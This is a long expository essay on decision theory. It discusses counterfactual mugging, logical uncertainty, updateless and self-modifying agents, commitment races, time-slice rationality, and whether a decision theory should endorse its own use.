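In the argument from self-modification, an agent's beliefs stay fixed until it next observes something. But real agents also learn by thinking. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes gets no new evidence about the board, yet she may change her mind about the best move. An agent that chooses a policy at time t therefore chooses it before doing most of the reasoning it will ever do.

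### A bet on a distant digit of pi

abramdemski illustrates the problem with an agent called Sandy. A predictor offers Sandy bets on digits of pi so far along that neither of them can beat chance without a long computation. She can't enforce payment, so she offers a bet only if she foresees that Sandy would pay after losing. Suppose Sandy wins $12 if the digit is even and owes $10 if it is odd. Before the computation, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $12 − ½ × $10 = $1 per bet. A policy of refusing is worth nothing, because the predictor won't offer the bet.

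Sandy is already updateless about its observations. If the bets were on coin tosses, it would pay its losses, because it would still judge policies by the original odds, when heads and tails were equally likely. But once the long computation shows that the digit is odd, Sandy can conclude that an even digit was never possible. It can redo its earlier calculation using what it now knows, give "even" a probability of zero, and find that a policy of paying loses $10. So it would refuse to pay, and the predictor, foreseeing this, never offers the bet.

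If Sandy could rewrite itself beforehand, it would want to freeze its estimates of mathematical facts, for the same reason it would want to be updateless about coins. But an agent stuck with its first estimates would never get better at mathematics. abramdemski's solution is to treat the results of calculations like observations. A policy specifies what to do if the digit is even and what to do if it is odd, and Sandy ranks policies using the probabilities it had before it computed anything.

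### Successors and updateless agents

Garrabrant noticed a problem with this. Ranking policies is a calculation, so the agent might compute the digit while doing it, even if nobody tells it the digit. He therefore gives the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing. The agent still learns facts that take more computing than this, but they affect its actions only as inputs to the policy.

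A table that pairs results with responses is equivalent to a program that does the calculations and then gives the matching response. So in this setting, a weak agent chooses a policy by choosing which program it will run when it has more computing power.

A self-modifying agent whose computing power grows does this. Suppose Sandy can compute very little on Monday and a great deal on Tuesday. On Monday it installs a program that will compute the digit on Tuesday and pay if the digit is odd. Tuesday's agent is the successor of Monday's agent, and it is updateless about the digit because it follows a policy that Monday's agent chose using Monday's probabilities. Garrabrant concludes that "the successor of X" and "updateless X" refer to the same thing, where X is whatever method the early agent uses to choose. If X is causal decision theory, both names refer to Son-of-CDT.

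This holds only if the agent expects installing a program to have the same consequences as later acting on it. Finnveden's example of Alice and Bob shows that the consequences may differ. In it, an evidential agent prefers a successor that differs from the most natural updateless version of itself. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, also describes a procedure like Garrabrant's as "not quite just a reformulation of son-of-X". An early agent free to install any program could replace itself with something quite unlike that procedure. But in the problems Demski examines, the good programs are mostly simple and rely on the agent's later beliefs for the difficult reasoning. One of them simply takes the act that is best according to those beliefs.

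### Whether to trust the successor

Garrabrant has two complaints about reasoning through successors. The first is that it is opaque, because one must work out what X will turn into and then predict what that new agent will do, while probably understanding it less well than X. The second is that it is poorly motivated, because someone who had good reasons to like the successor would describe it directly, without mentioning X, and the philosophical reasons for liking X don't automatically apply to the successor.

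A commenter replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. On this view, we have no more need to study the successor than any other decision X might make.

The reply works for anyone who trusts X with this decision. But people usually come to trust an agent by watching it make choices that it understands and can correct, and it may neither understand nor be able to correct its choice of successor. A person might trust a causal agent to run a business and still not want the successor that pays $100 million to whoever kept a copy of the agent's old code. Garrabrant points out that an agent that is updateless only about observations hands control to a simple policy it understands, whereas Monday's Sandy hands control to something more powerful that it does not understand. He compares Sandy's position to that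 of people who build an AI system more capable than they are.

### Choosing when to commit

Someone has to decide how long the early agent thinks before it commits. Demski's procedure uses logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. The agent runs logical induction for a short time, chooses a policy, and then runs it for much longer to get the information that the policy uses.

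Suppose the mugger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the first stage is too short for the agent to compute the digit, the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half and chooses to pay, as it would with a coin. If the agent has time to compute the digit and learns that the mugger will ask for money, it refuses.

Timing also matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out exactly what she will predict. If it works out her prediction before choosing a policy, it will take both boxes, and she will learn to expect this from such agents and leave box B empty. But if it chooses its policy early enough for her to reproduce the calculation, she can see that it has settled on taking only B, and she fills the box.

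A shorter first stage lets the agent handle easier digits and weaker predictors, but leaves it with worse beliefs when it commits. Demski calls the procedure a "dirty trick" because it includes no rule for when to stop. He adds in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time.

Poor early beliefs often do little harm, because the policy can be to do whatever looks best after further calculation. However, the early beliefs also determine where the policy makes exceptions. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home after a rain forecast loses 7 units on average, and such forecasts come 40% of the time, so always doing this loses 2.8 units a day on average. Suppose that the early agent gives a probability of 2% to some piece of false arithmetic, and believes that if the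 arithmetic were true, someone would give it 500 units for having this policy for a day. It then expects the policy to gain 10 units and lose 2.8, so it installs the policy. After a little more computing, the successor proves that the arithmetic is false, but it still leaves the umbrella at home when rain is forecast, because it goes on giving the impossible case its old weight of 2%.

The tiling theorems do not rule out such an agent, since they apply no matter how bad the fixed beliefs are. Demski and colleagues call the starting beliefs of an agent that learns by computing "terrible". Those beliefs can be almost anything before the agent has had time to think, so Demski and colleagues doubt that it should do whatever it would have committed to at that point.

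The agent could choose a policy of waiting until it has thought more. But it will do so only if it correctly judges how unreliable its early beliefs are, and an agent that is wrong about arithmetic may be wrong about that too.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to use later calculations wherever that is advantageous, as it uses the demonstration flips in Version A of the biased coin. This requires them to define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest the agent's entire state of belief. But at any moment the agent has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing its entire state of belief would be far longer than any of them. They outline a way around this but have only conjectures about whether the resulting agent would be stable.

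### The incentive to commit first

Wei Dai pointed out in reply to Garrabrant that when several agents deal with each other, each may have a reason to commit before it has thought enough. If an AI's initial decision process gets too little computing time, its probabilities will be noisy and it may make a terrible decision. If it gets too much, it may learn what other AIs have committed to and have to adapt. Each builder therefore has an incentive to allow less time than would otherwise be best, so that its AI commits first and the others adapt to it. Dai expects a damaging arms race and says he doesn't know how to avoid it.

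The game of chicken shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a driver gets 3 if she drives on and the other swerves, 1 if she swerves and the other drives on, and −10 if both drive on. An agent in this game suspects that if it thinks any longer, it will discover that the other driver has committed to driving on, and will then have to swerve and get 1. If it commits to driving on now, and s is the probability that the other will swerve in response, it expects

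3s − 10(1 − s) = 13s − 10

This is more than 1 if s is above 11/13, or about 85%. Two agents that each begin with s at 90% will both commit immediately, each expecting 1.7, and crash. With a few more moments of thought, each might have learned that the other was reasoning the same way. Demski describes such a contest as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Yudkowsky objected to this picture in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He thinks updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they respond to it in the way their past selves would have wanted, so learning can't make them abandon a good plan. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as one of deciding in advance which acts should depend on which information. Letting an act depend on what the other driver does avoids a crash, but it also lets the other driver exploit that dependence.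 Agents with different early beliefs will make this decision differently and may fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky's point answers the worry about learning more once an agent has a good policy, but it doesn't help the two drivers, who have to choose their policies before they know much about each other.

One participant in that discussion suggested that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay a mugger who used a real coin. But once it had computed a digit of pi, it would refuse to pay a mugger who used that digit, and so it would miss the reward such muggers offer when the digit comes out the other way. The participant was willing to accept this because such muggers are probably rare. Soto doubted that learning by observation and learning by calculation are sharply distinct. He also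 thought that other agents might still commit before calculating and gain an advantage from it. The proposal would let an agent correct its mistakes about arithmetic, but the agent would swerve if a rival had already committed to driving on.

### Supposing that the digit were different

It is also unclear what it would mean for a predictor to consider a different digit of pi. She can consider a different coin flip by running the agent's program with "heads" as its input instead of "tails", but if she gives it a different digit, the agent may do the calculation itself and notice that the answer is false. The discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes Soto, who explains that the predictor would have to falsify the agent's own calculation, and that there is no principled way to identify which part of a program computes a given fact.

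The mugging may then violate the assumption that payoffs depend only on behaviour. *Doubts about Updatelessness* imagines two agents that have both computed the digit and know it is one for which the predictor hands out money. Each can adopt a policy of paying on the other outcome at almost no cost, since it is nearly sure that outcome will never happen. To check whether each agent would pay, the predictor supposes that the digit had come out the other way and tries to alter the agent's calculation to match. She finds and changes the calculation in one agent, which then expects to lose money and refuses. She doesn't recognise the calculation in the other agent's code, so that agent still believes the true digit and adopts the policy of paying. She therefore rewards only the second agent, even though both actually behave the same way.

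The post also argues that the case for committing as early as possible is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a predictor will pay $2 if a bit turns out to be 1, provided the agent would have paid her $1 had it been 0. Before she reveals the bit, the agent can look at a clue that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. Paying regardless of the clue is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the clue is 1 is worth

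½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

As with the demonstration flips in Version A, the agent does better by using the clue if the predictor holds it fixed when she considers the other value of the bit. An agent that could foresee the clue could account for it in an early policy, but one that couldn't would do better to look at the clue before committing. The post suggests that agents should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. This advice is harder to follow in chicken, because the other driver's choice may depend on what the agent decides to learn.

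### Learning before committing

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth accepts that a powerful agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating for the purpose of future decisions, but he denies that people should therefore build it to be updateless from the start. An agent that was updateless from its creation might give up resources in our universe for the sake of universes that its builders already know are not real. Its starting beliefs would never lose their influence, however much it learned. Wyeth calls this an alignment failure, even if the agent becomes powerful. He wants agents to keep updating at least until they are smarter than we are and know more.

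Wyeth sees two ways to achieve this. Designers could withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent reaches roughly human intelligence. The agent might want to change itself before then, which he thinks is tolerable for a while. Or they could build an agent that doesn't want to modify itself early on, because its starting beliefs make it cautious or because it trusts only its designers to edit its code. He also expects agents that commit too early to lose out to agents that learn first. That seems likely in a world with few predictors, but less so if rivals can exploit anyone who hasn't committed.

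In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin look for a way to repair commitments that an agent made without having thought of some possibility, such as a rule that a board game player discovers mid-game. When their agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its starting beliefs to include it and reconsiders its commitment using the revised beliefs. It does not revise its starting beliefs when it only learns which of the known possibilities is real, so it still pays the mugger after heads. They point out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to think of what matters, and the more often it will need such repairs.

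Soto thinks this leaves the trade-off in place, because a rival may be able to exploit an agent that is known to revise its commitments. A defender answered that if the agent has specific reasons to expect exploitation, its revised beliefs can give it reason to stop revising. If it has no such reasons, assuming that revising will do harm would be arbitrary.

### Possibilities closed before the change

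Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, objects that self-modification preserves the wrong values. The successor ignores possibilities that the agent had already ruled out when it changed itself, including those it ruled out by calculation. Suppose that by Monday Sandy has computed the first thousand digits of pi, and a mugger then bases her game on the 500th. If that is a digit for which she asks for money, Sandy will install a policy of refusing. It would have installed a policy of paying if it had changed itself before computing the digit.

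Nesov concludes that an agent needs values that already cover closed possibilities and unfinished calculations, so preserving the values it has when it modifies itself isn't enough. He would keep only the definition of those values fixed. Versions of the agent with different amounts of computing power would then cooperate as unrelated agents do, without having to share one early calculation. Dai asked how anyone knows such cooperation is possible in general, and Nesov admitted he was "utterly confused" about how to define the values.

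Wyeth regards the behavior that Nesov considers a defect as sensible, and sees no strong reason for an agent to ignore what it already knows or to undo updates it has already made. According to Sandy's beliefs on Monday, paying the mugger who uses the 500th digit loses $10 and can't gain anything, so Sandy's wish to modify itself gives it no reason to pay her. If Sandy ought to pay, the reason must be a commitment it never had the chance to make.

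## Acting on commitments that were never made

Suppose an agent that has never changed itself meets the mugger. She explains the game, reports that the coin landed heads and asks for $10. The agent believes her, but it had no chance to commit to paying because it had never heard of the game. It can see that if it had heard of the game early enough, it would have made that commitment, because the policy of paying was worth $45 before the toss. Should it pay now?

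The argument from self-modification doesn't show that the agent should pay, because an agent that first gets access to its code after the coin has landed heads will leave itself free to refuse. It may well adopt a policy of paying in future muggings, but that policy won't cover the current one. The argument supports only the claim that the agent would now be paying if it had been able to rewrite itself earlier. Concluding that it should pay requires a further premise, that an agent should act as though it had made the commitments it would have made given the chance.

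Citing agents that really did commit doesn't help defend this premise. As Schwarz points out, those agents don't decide anything when the time comes, whereas the unbound agent still has to decide.

### Getting the results without the opportunity

MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent can get the benefits of committing without ever having the chance to commit. Their example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Causal and evidential agents expect $11,000 in this problem, but would expect $990,010 if they had committed to leaving box A behind whenever they saw that box B was full. Suppose an agent that made no commitment sees that B is full, realises that it would have liked to commit, and leaves A behind for that reason. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time, so agents that reason this way also average $990,010.

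Imagine 1,000 agents of this kind and 1,000 that take whatever they see:

| | Find B full | Find B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as they would have committed to act | 990 agents get $1,000,000 each | 10 agents get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 10 agents get $1,001,000 each | 990 agents get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The agents in the top row are far richer on average. But among agents who find B full, those who take both boxes are $1,000 richer, and an agent who sees that B is full knows it is in that column. The figures show that it is good to be the kind of agent that honours commitments it wishes it had made, but a defender of taking both boxes can accept all of them and still take both.

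The figures also hold only if the predictor foresaw this particular piece of reasoning. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve and give things up for the sake of "commitments" that never earned them anything. Suppose a woman first comes across the idea of honouring commitments she wishes she had made when she is forty, but an imperfect predictor based its forecast on her at thirty, when she would have refused to pay. If the mugger relies on that forecast, paying now costs her $10, and she would have got nothing even if the coin had landed tails.

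The mugging also differs from the original Newcomb's problem, as one participant in an online debate about the mugging pointed out. When box B is opaque, an agent that acts as though it had committed to taking only B will probably find that the predictor treated it as committed and that it has won a million dollars. In the mugging, after the coin lands heads, the agent would prefer to find that it was never committed to paying, and it will find this if it refuses to pay.

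DiGiovanni quotes a question Carlsmith asks about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, Carlsmith would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid the driver. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. On the figures used earlier, being bound to pay saves the hitchhiker $979,010 on average, so even a device that cost $100,000 would be worth buying. Someone who could be relied on to pay without the device would save the $100,000 as well.

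This is a good reason to become someone who can be relied on to pay. If someone has reached the city without being like that, it is less clear that this gives him a reason to pay. The bomb would force him to lose either $1,000 or an arm, but without it he can walk away and lose nothing.

DiGiovanni replies with a similar question. Suppose your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless, and the driver demands that she burn $5. Why doesn't she just burn it? DiGiovanni thinks Carlsmith's question sounds equally odd once you regard the person in the city as a different decision-maker from the person in the desert. However, he doesn't mention whether the driver had predicted what the mother would do. If the driver had rescued you only because she foresaw that your mother would burn the money, it would be less obvious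 that your mother should refuse, and her position would be much closer to the hitchhiker's.

### Thinking about the mugging beforehand

Anyone who considers the mugging in the abstract does so beforehand, without knowing how a future mugger's coin will land. By her present beliefs, a way of deciding that pays muggers has a higher expected value than one that refuses. So she has reason to want to decide that way herself, just as she would want it in a machine she was designing. Defenders of paying add that decision theory is meant to guide later choices, so if she has concluded that paying is right, she should apply that conclusion when heads comes up rather than start again from what she has just learned.

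The participant who drew the contrast with Newcomb's problem replied that this covers only future muggings, which were never the hard cases. Someone may meet the mugger before she has thought about the problem, and paying then needs its own justification. If we say that decision theory simply is thinking ahead, we settle the question by definition.

One answer is that evolution, a programmer or a teacher shaped how every agent decides, so some of its thinking was done in advance. An agent without any such history would have no way of recognising a mugging, and it would make little sense to criticise anything it did. On this view, an agent that refuses a few muggings and then starts paying has made some mistakes and learned from them. But an agent might learn about muggings from reliable reports and then meet only one mugger in its life. If a few early refusals are excusable, refusing that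 one mugger seems excusable too.

Defenders also point out that agents who pay do better on average. Using this as a reason to pay after heads begs the question, because the average includes what happens on tails, and the dispute is about whether tails should still count. The usual reply, that tails can be ignored because the agent knows it didn't happen, also begs the question, because it assumes that an agent should choose by its updated beliefs. The objector admitted having no argument from first principles for considering only the actual outcome, and defended it as the place where most people start.

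Most people also find paying harder to accept when the stakes rise. Suppose the mugger tosses a fair coin and asks for the agent's hand on heads, but on tails saves the agent's life if it was disposed to give up the hand. Anyone who values their life more than their hand should be glad to commit to this before the toss. After heads, "you would have agreed to it" seems a weak reason to lose a hand. This reluctance suggests that people are willing to pay $10 partly because $10 is so little, but it doesn't refute the case for paying, since the calculation has the same form as before.

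A symmetrical version of the game, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, finally persuaded the objector. With the sums used here, the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $100 if she predicts that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay either way finishes $90 ahead however the coin lands, and one that would refuse either way gets nothing. Agents who pay are therefore richer in the actual world, so the case for paying doesn't depend on caring about an outcome that didn't occur.

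This is a difficulty for causal agents, but it is weaker evidence for updatelessness than it seems. An evidential agent that has updated on heads may pay anyway, because paying now is evidence that it would have paid on tails. In the ordinary mugging there is no such reward after heads, so an agent that refuses is $10 better off.

### The earlier self as another agent

The case for paying treats the agent before and after the toss as a single decision-maker who should stick to one plan. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that rationality doesn't require this. He holds that what a person ought to believe at one time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

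Hedden contrasts a physicist called Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day, with a conference at which physicists defend a dozen different interpretations. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden thinks this is because Frank has the same evidence at lunch as he had at breakfast, whereas the physicists at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence. If he is right, the contrast doesn't show that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they needn't agree with each other.

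He also considers a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate should believe from the evidence she has, without first deciding whether either of them is the original woman. He concludes from this that rational requirements don't depend on personal identity.

Hedden's paper is only about belief, though he discusses action elsewhere. DiGiovanni applies the idea to cases like the mugging. The agent before the toss and the agent that has seen heads have different evidence, so neither needs to adopt the other's point of view. The later agent chooses only the later act, and it should choose the act that is best from its own point of view. Together, the two may carry out a sequence of acts that is worse, by values they share, than another sequence available to them. DiGiovanni holds that this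 outcome depends on both agents' decisions, so neither fully controls it, and that it is no more a sign of irrationality than two strangers' failure to coordinate.

He thinks the earlier self should make a real commitment that binds the later self if it can. But an intention alone does not bind the later self, and he thinks the later self has no more duty to carry it out than other people have to follow a social norm just because someone has endorsed it.

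One objection is that there is always a gap between intending and acting, so nobody could get anything done without following through on their intentions. DiGiovanni replies that people usually learn nothing relevant in the gap, or else the intention already determines what they do and leaves nothing to decide. He is also unpersuaded by the fact that people often get their later selves to do unpleasant things. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise once she is there than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret wants to keep it because of her conscience. But he finds it hard to imagine psyching himself up to leave $1,000 in a transparent box and then feeling bad about taking it.

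An earlier self may want to overrule a later one, even though the later one has the same values and knows more, because the later self's knowledge changes what it can gain. Once the hitchhiker knows it is safe, for example, it can no longer get itself rescued by paying.

Some defenders of paying reply that the later self is choosing a policy for all such situations, and that "pay if asked" is the most profitable policy. DiGiovanni rightly answers that this reply is circular, because the policy is most profitable only according to beliefs the later self no longer holds. But his own view is hardly neutral, since he describes time-slice rationality as an account of what it means for an agent to win, and an updateless agent would reject that account from the start. Hedden's duplicates don't settle the matter either, because they show what someone should believe given her evidence. An updateless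 agent that has seen heads also believes the coin landed heads, and disagrees only about whether that belief should change its policy.

Time-slice rationality also doesn't require causal decision theory. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggests that an agent could base its choice on the links between its decision and a prediction, and so take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but still refuse to pay the mugger after the coin lands heads.

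### When nobody could have committed

DiGiovanni agrees that it might be worth convincing oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. He is more concerned about cases where there is no "beforehand". Some writers on anthropics, which studies how to reason about one's own existence and place in the world, defend a view about probabilities by showing that anyone who rejected it would accept a series of bets that was sure to lose money. Armstrong could ask what Sleeping Beauty would want on Sunday, before the experiment. But suppose a machine tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. These people had no earlier selves who could have wanted to bind them.

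The same difficulty arises in logic. Suppose a mugger bases her game on whether 7 is a prime number, and asks for money because it is. An agent built knowing simple arithmetic was never unsure of this. To work out what it "would have committed to", it must invent a state of belief in which 7 might not be prime, and choose a probability that it isn't. The agent should pay if it chooses one half, but refuse if it chooses less than 1/11, and nothing in its past determines which probability to use.

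Even in the ordinary mugging, the agent learned about the game and the result of the toss in the same conversation, so it never knew about the game while thinking the toss was still open. This matters less than in the other two cases. If the agent previously gave some small probability m to meeting such a mugger, and believed her coin was fair, then a policy of paying was worth m × $45. That is positive however small m is, so the agent can tell that it would have wanted to pay without making up a value for m.

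### Two ways of being updateless

"Updateless" can describe two kinds of behaviour. An agent that is updateless from the moment it modifies itself follows the policy that was best according to its beliefs at that moment. An agent that is updateless all the way back follows the policy that is best according to a starting set of beliefs from before it had any evidence. It honours the commitments it would have made from that starting point, even if it never had the chance to make them.

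In the table, "in time" means before the mugger examines the agent and tosses her coin, or before the driver reads the agent's intentions. "Too late" means after the agent has seen heads or reached the city.

| | Changed itself in time | Changed itself too late | Updateless all the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, heads showing | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
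| A new mugging or rescue later on | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The situation in the middle column is common in the mugging but rare in the hitchhiker's case. An unmodified agent that meets the mugger sees heads half the time. An unmodified hitchhiker reaches the city only when the driver misreads it, which happens one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, it dies in the desert without having to decide whether to pay.

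Among agents that get no chance to change themselves in time, those that are updateless all the way back therefore do much better on average. They gain $45 in the mugging and $979,010 in the hitchhiker's case. But these are averages over everyone who enters the problem. An agent that first gets access to its code in the city has already been rescued, so it expects to lose $1,000 and gain nothing by going all the way back, and it won't make that change. The same limit leaves a self-modified causal agent open to retro blackmail. An agent could be updateless all the way back if someone built it that way or if it came to believe that it ought to honour commitments it never made, but wanting to rewrite itself is not enough.

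It is also uncertain how far back "all the way" goes. A commenter on Elias Schmied's post about commitment imagined someone who sets aside most of what she has learned when choosing a policy. She might no longer have any reason to think her values are common elsewhere in the universe, and so might give other values more weight when deciding what to work for. Schmied replied that if she went all the way, she would also have to set aside the evidence that the universe is large enough to contain anyone else. He saw no sense in selectively keeping what physicists have told her while forgetting everything about her own civilisation.

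### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes separating this subject from decision theory. Decision theory would cover which choice is rational, and commitment theory would cover how an agent can bind its later selves, even to choices that are irrational when the time comes. He invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to always do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it would refuse a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay, and would pay the driver after reaching the city. Schmied thinks this commitment leads to the same choices as functional decision theory without requiring anyone to believe that a choice can affect the past.

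He calls the great commitment tautologically good. For problems that haven't begun, this claim is close to the argument from self-modification, and it is convincing if the commitment really binds. But the commitment as worded also covers problems that have already begun, and for those it is not tautologically good. A woman who makes the commitment when the mugger is already in front of her and the coin shows heads loses $10 by including this mugging and gains nothing. By her own beliefs, she would do better to exempt this mugging and become updateless only from that moment on.

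Schmied expects the exemption to make little difference for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. He may be right about elaborate predictors, but a driver can still misjudge a person and take her to the city when she isn't bound to pay.

Schmied acknowledges that whether people can bind themselves in this way is an empirical question. One reader reported that when he reached the invitation, part of his mind began trying to make the commitment while another part screamed that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. His report somewhat supports DiGiovanni's doubts about intentions.

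Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, it will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent, and she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he predicted that she would see it and take the right-hand box. If he had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, he would have put nothing in it. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

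If she commits beforehand to taking the left-hand box, she will almost certainly have no cleaning to do, and her risk of burning to death is 1 in 10^24. The commitment is worth making unless she thinks burning to death is more than 10^24 times as bad as the cleaning. If she commits and then sees the bomb, she has to take the left-hand box and die. Schmied imagines her doing so in tears, out of loyalty to her past self.

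In another reader's ending, she takes the glitter. The bomb is strong evidence that the predictor expected her to take the right-hand box, and he knew her better than she knew herself, so her commitment was probably never as firm as she thought. This ending fits the odds better than Schmied's, because a woman who sees the bomb is far more likely to have overestimated her resolve than to have met a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. But it doesn't settle what she should do if her resolve is real.

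Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He didn't want to accept that people should force their later selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, in which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments, and that researchers already treat the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as separate from the choice of whether to update. He also said he didn't think his reframing ultimately worked as a theory, and had meant it mainly to help the two camps talk to each other. Dai feared that this too might backfire, with more people taking the recommendations seriously in the short run but disagreeing more than ever about what "rational" meant.

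## Whether instability makes a decision theory irrational

One way to settle what "rational" means is to ask whether an agent that chose rationally would want to go on choosing that way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use", or in other words to be reflectively stable. This gives an argument against both standard theories:

1. A correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use.
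2. CDT and EDT do not.
3. So neither of them is correct.

Line 2 holds for agents that expect to meet predictors and can rewrite themselves in time. A causal agent would rewrite itself to follow Son-of-CDT, and an evidential agent would bind itself before it could see into the transparent boxes. Most of the dispute is about line 1.

### The case for self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares would keep the word "rational" for ways of deciding that our best theory of rational action endorses. They give a theory some credit for exposing its own flaws if it implies that its followers should change their method as soon as possible, but they don't consider such a theory a strong candidate for the correct one.

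The dispute so far is partly about words, but Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from results. They say supporters of all three theories could agree that it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, because she would get more of what she wants out of life. If one of the other theories were correct, her parents might have to hide the textbooks that teach it from her. Yudkowsky and Soares say this argument gives their other arguments their force. They would plausibly endorse binding oneself if it really were necessary for getting more utility. So self-endorsement matters to them largely because of its connection with doing well.

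Arbital gives more weight to consistency. Its main example is the causal agent that hires an armed guard at 7 a.m., before the prediction, and pays to dismiss him at 8. Arbital compares this agent to people who pay $1 to throw a switch and then $1 more to throw it back, which behavioural economists regard as a sign of irrationality. New information may change what an agent wants to do, but Arbital holds that a rational agent with constant values shouldn't be able to predict that its preferences will reverse.

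The comparison is only partly fair. The agent wastes its money only because the second offer surprises it. If it had known at 7 that it could dismiss the guard, it would have realized the predictor would foresee the dismissal, and it would have paid only for a guard it couldn't dismiss. But even without the waste, the agent at 7 and the agent at 8 want different things done at 8, and each will pay to get what it wants.

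Arbital also argues that the logical view is simpler. On the causal view there are two subjects to study, rational decisions and the complicated irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self, while on the logical view there is only one. Arbital likens the causal view to a theory of knowledge on which we should follow the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, where we should believe whatever Fred says. A causal decision theorist can answer that the 7 a.m. cut-off is less arbitrary than the exception for Fred, because it separates what the agent could still affect at 7 from what it couldn't.

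### Wanting to be a different kind of agent

Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT doesn't endorse itself and see nothing wrong with that. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem*, advises committing yourself to one box while you can still influence the predictor, but holds that after that point the evidence "unequivocally supports two-boxing as the rational option". Burgess's later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this with the toxin puzzle and concludes that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A machine that rewrites its code can commit itself to the act without forming the intention.

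The philosopher James Joyce defends a similar position with a story that Arbital quotes. Rachel takes the money in a Newcomb problem and gets $1,000. Irene refuses it and gets rich. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse. Joyce says Rachel can admit that she does and still hold that she was right to take the money, since $1,000 was the most she could have got. She is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The philosopher Richard Chappell likewise separates dispositions that are good to have from acts that are rational.

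Joyce's position fits self-modification well. If Rachel could rewrite herself before the prediction, CDT would recommend it, because she would get Irene's options. She would later leave $1,000 behind, which is a mistake by CDT's standards, but she would get a million dollars.

Arbital replies that Rachel takes both boxes only because she believes she can't control her type. Her algorithm is working out which type she is as she chooses, and it could have come out the other way in the same sense that anyone could have acted differently. Arbital borrows an example from the writer Gary Drescher: you control, by raising your hand today, whether it is true that the state of the universe a billion years ago would lead to your raising it. If that counts as control, Rachel controls her type. Joyce can grant that the truth about Rachel's type depends on her choice in this sense and still deny that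 this gives her a reason to leave the money. The dispute is then about Newcomb's problem itself, and Rachel's wish to change herself has no bearing on it.

An agent can also have reason to turn itself into almost anything. Carlsmith, who favours taking one box, points out that if a predictor gave millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth rewriting yourself to believe it, even though the belief would still be false. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, makes the same point about principles of choice. If a madman were torturing everyone who held any given correct principle, they would have reason to regret holding it, but the principle would still be correct. Pruss compares this to an example that Xenophon attributes to Socrates, in which a wise man suffers for his wisdom because a tyrant kidnaps him to serve as an adviser.

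These examples refute line 1 as it stands, since no theory would endorse its own use in every possible world. Carlsmith suggests repairing it by counting only changes whose advantages are robust, or only changes that help in some class of "fair" problems. The second repair handles both examples, because the madman and the eccentric predictor respond to people's beliefs rather than their actions, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to actions.

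But the repair brings back the dispute over which problems are fair. CDT fails to endorse itself in fair problems if they include Newcomb's problem, but it passes if they exclude it, as causal decision theorists prefer. Anyone using line 1 against CDT therefore has to defend the broader class of fair problems first.

### Blaming the inability to bind oneself

Other defenders of the standard theories say the fault lies in the agent's situation. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines a suggestion by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who start from a case with no predictor.

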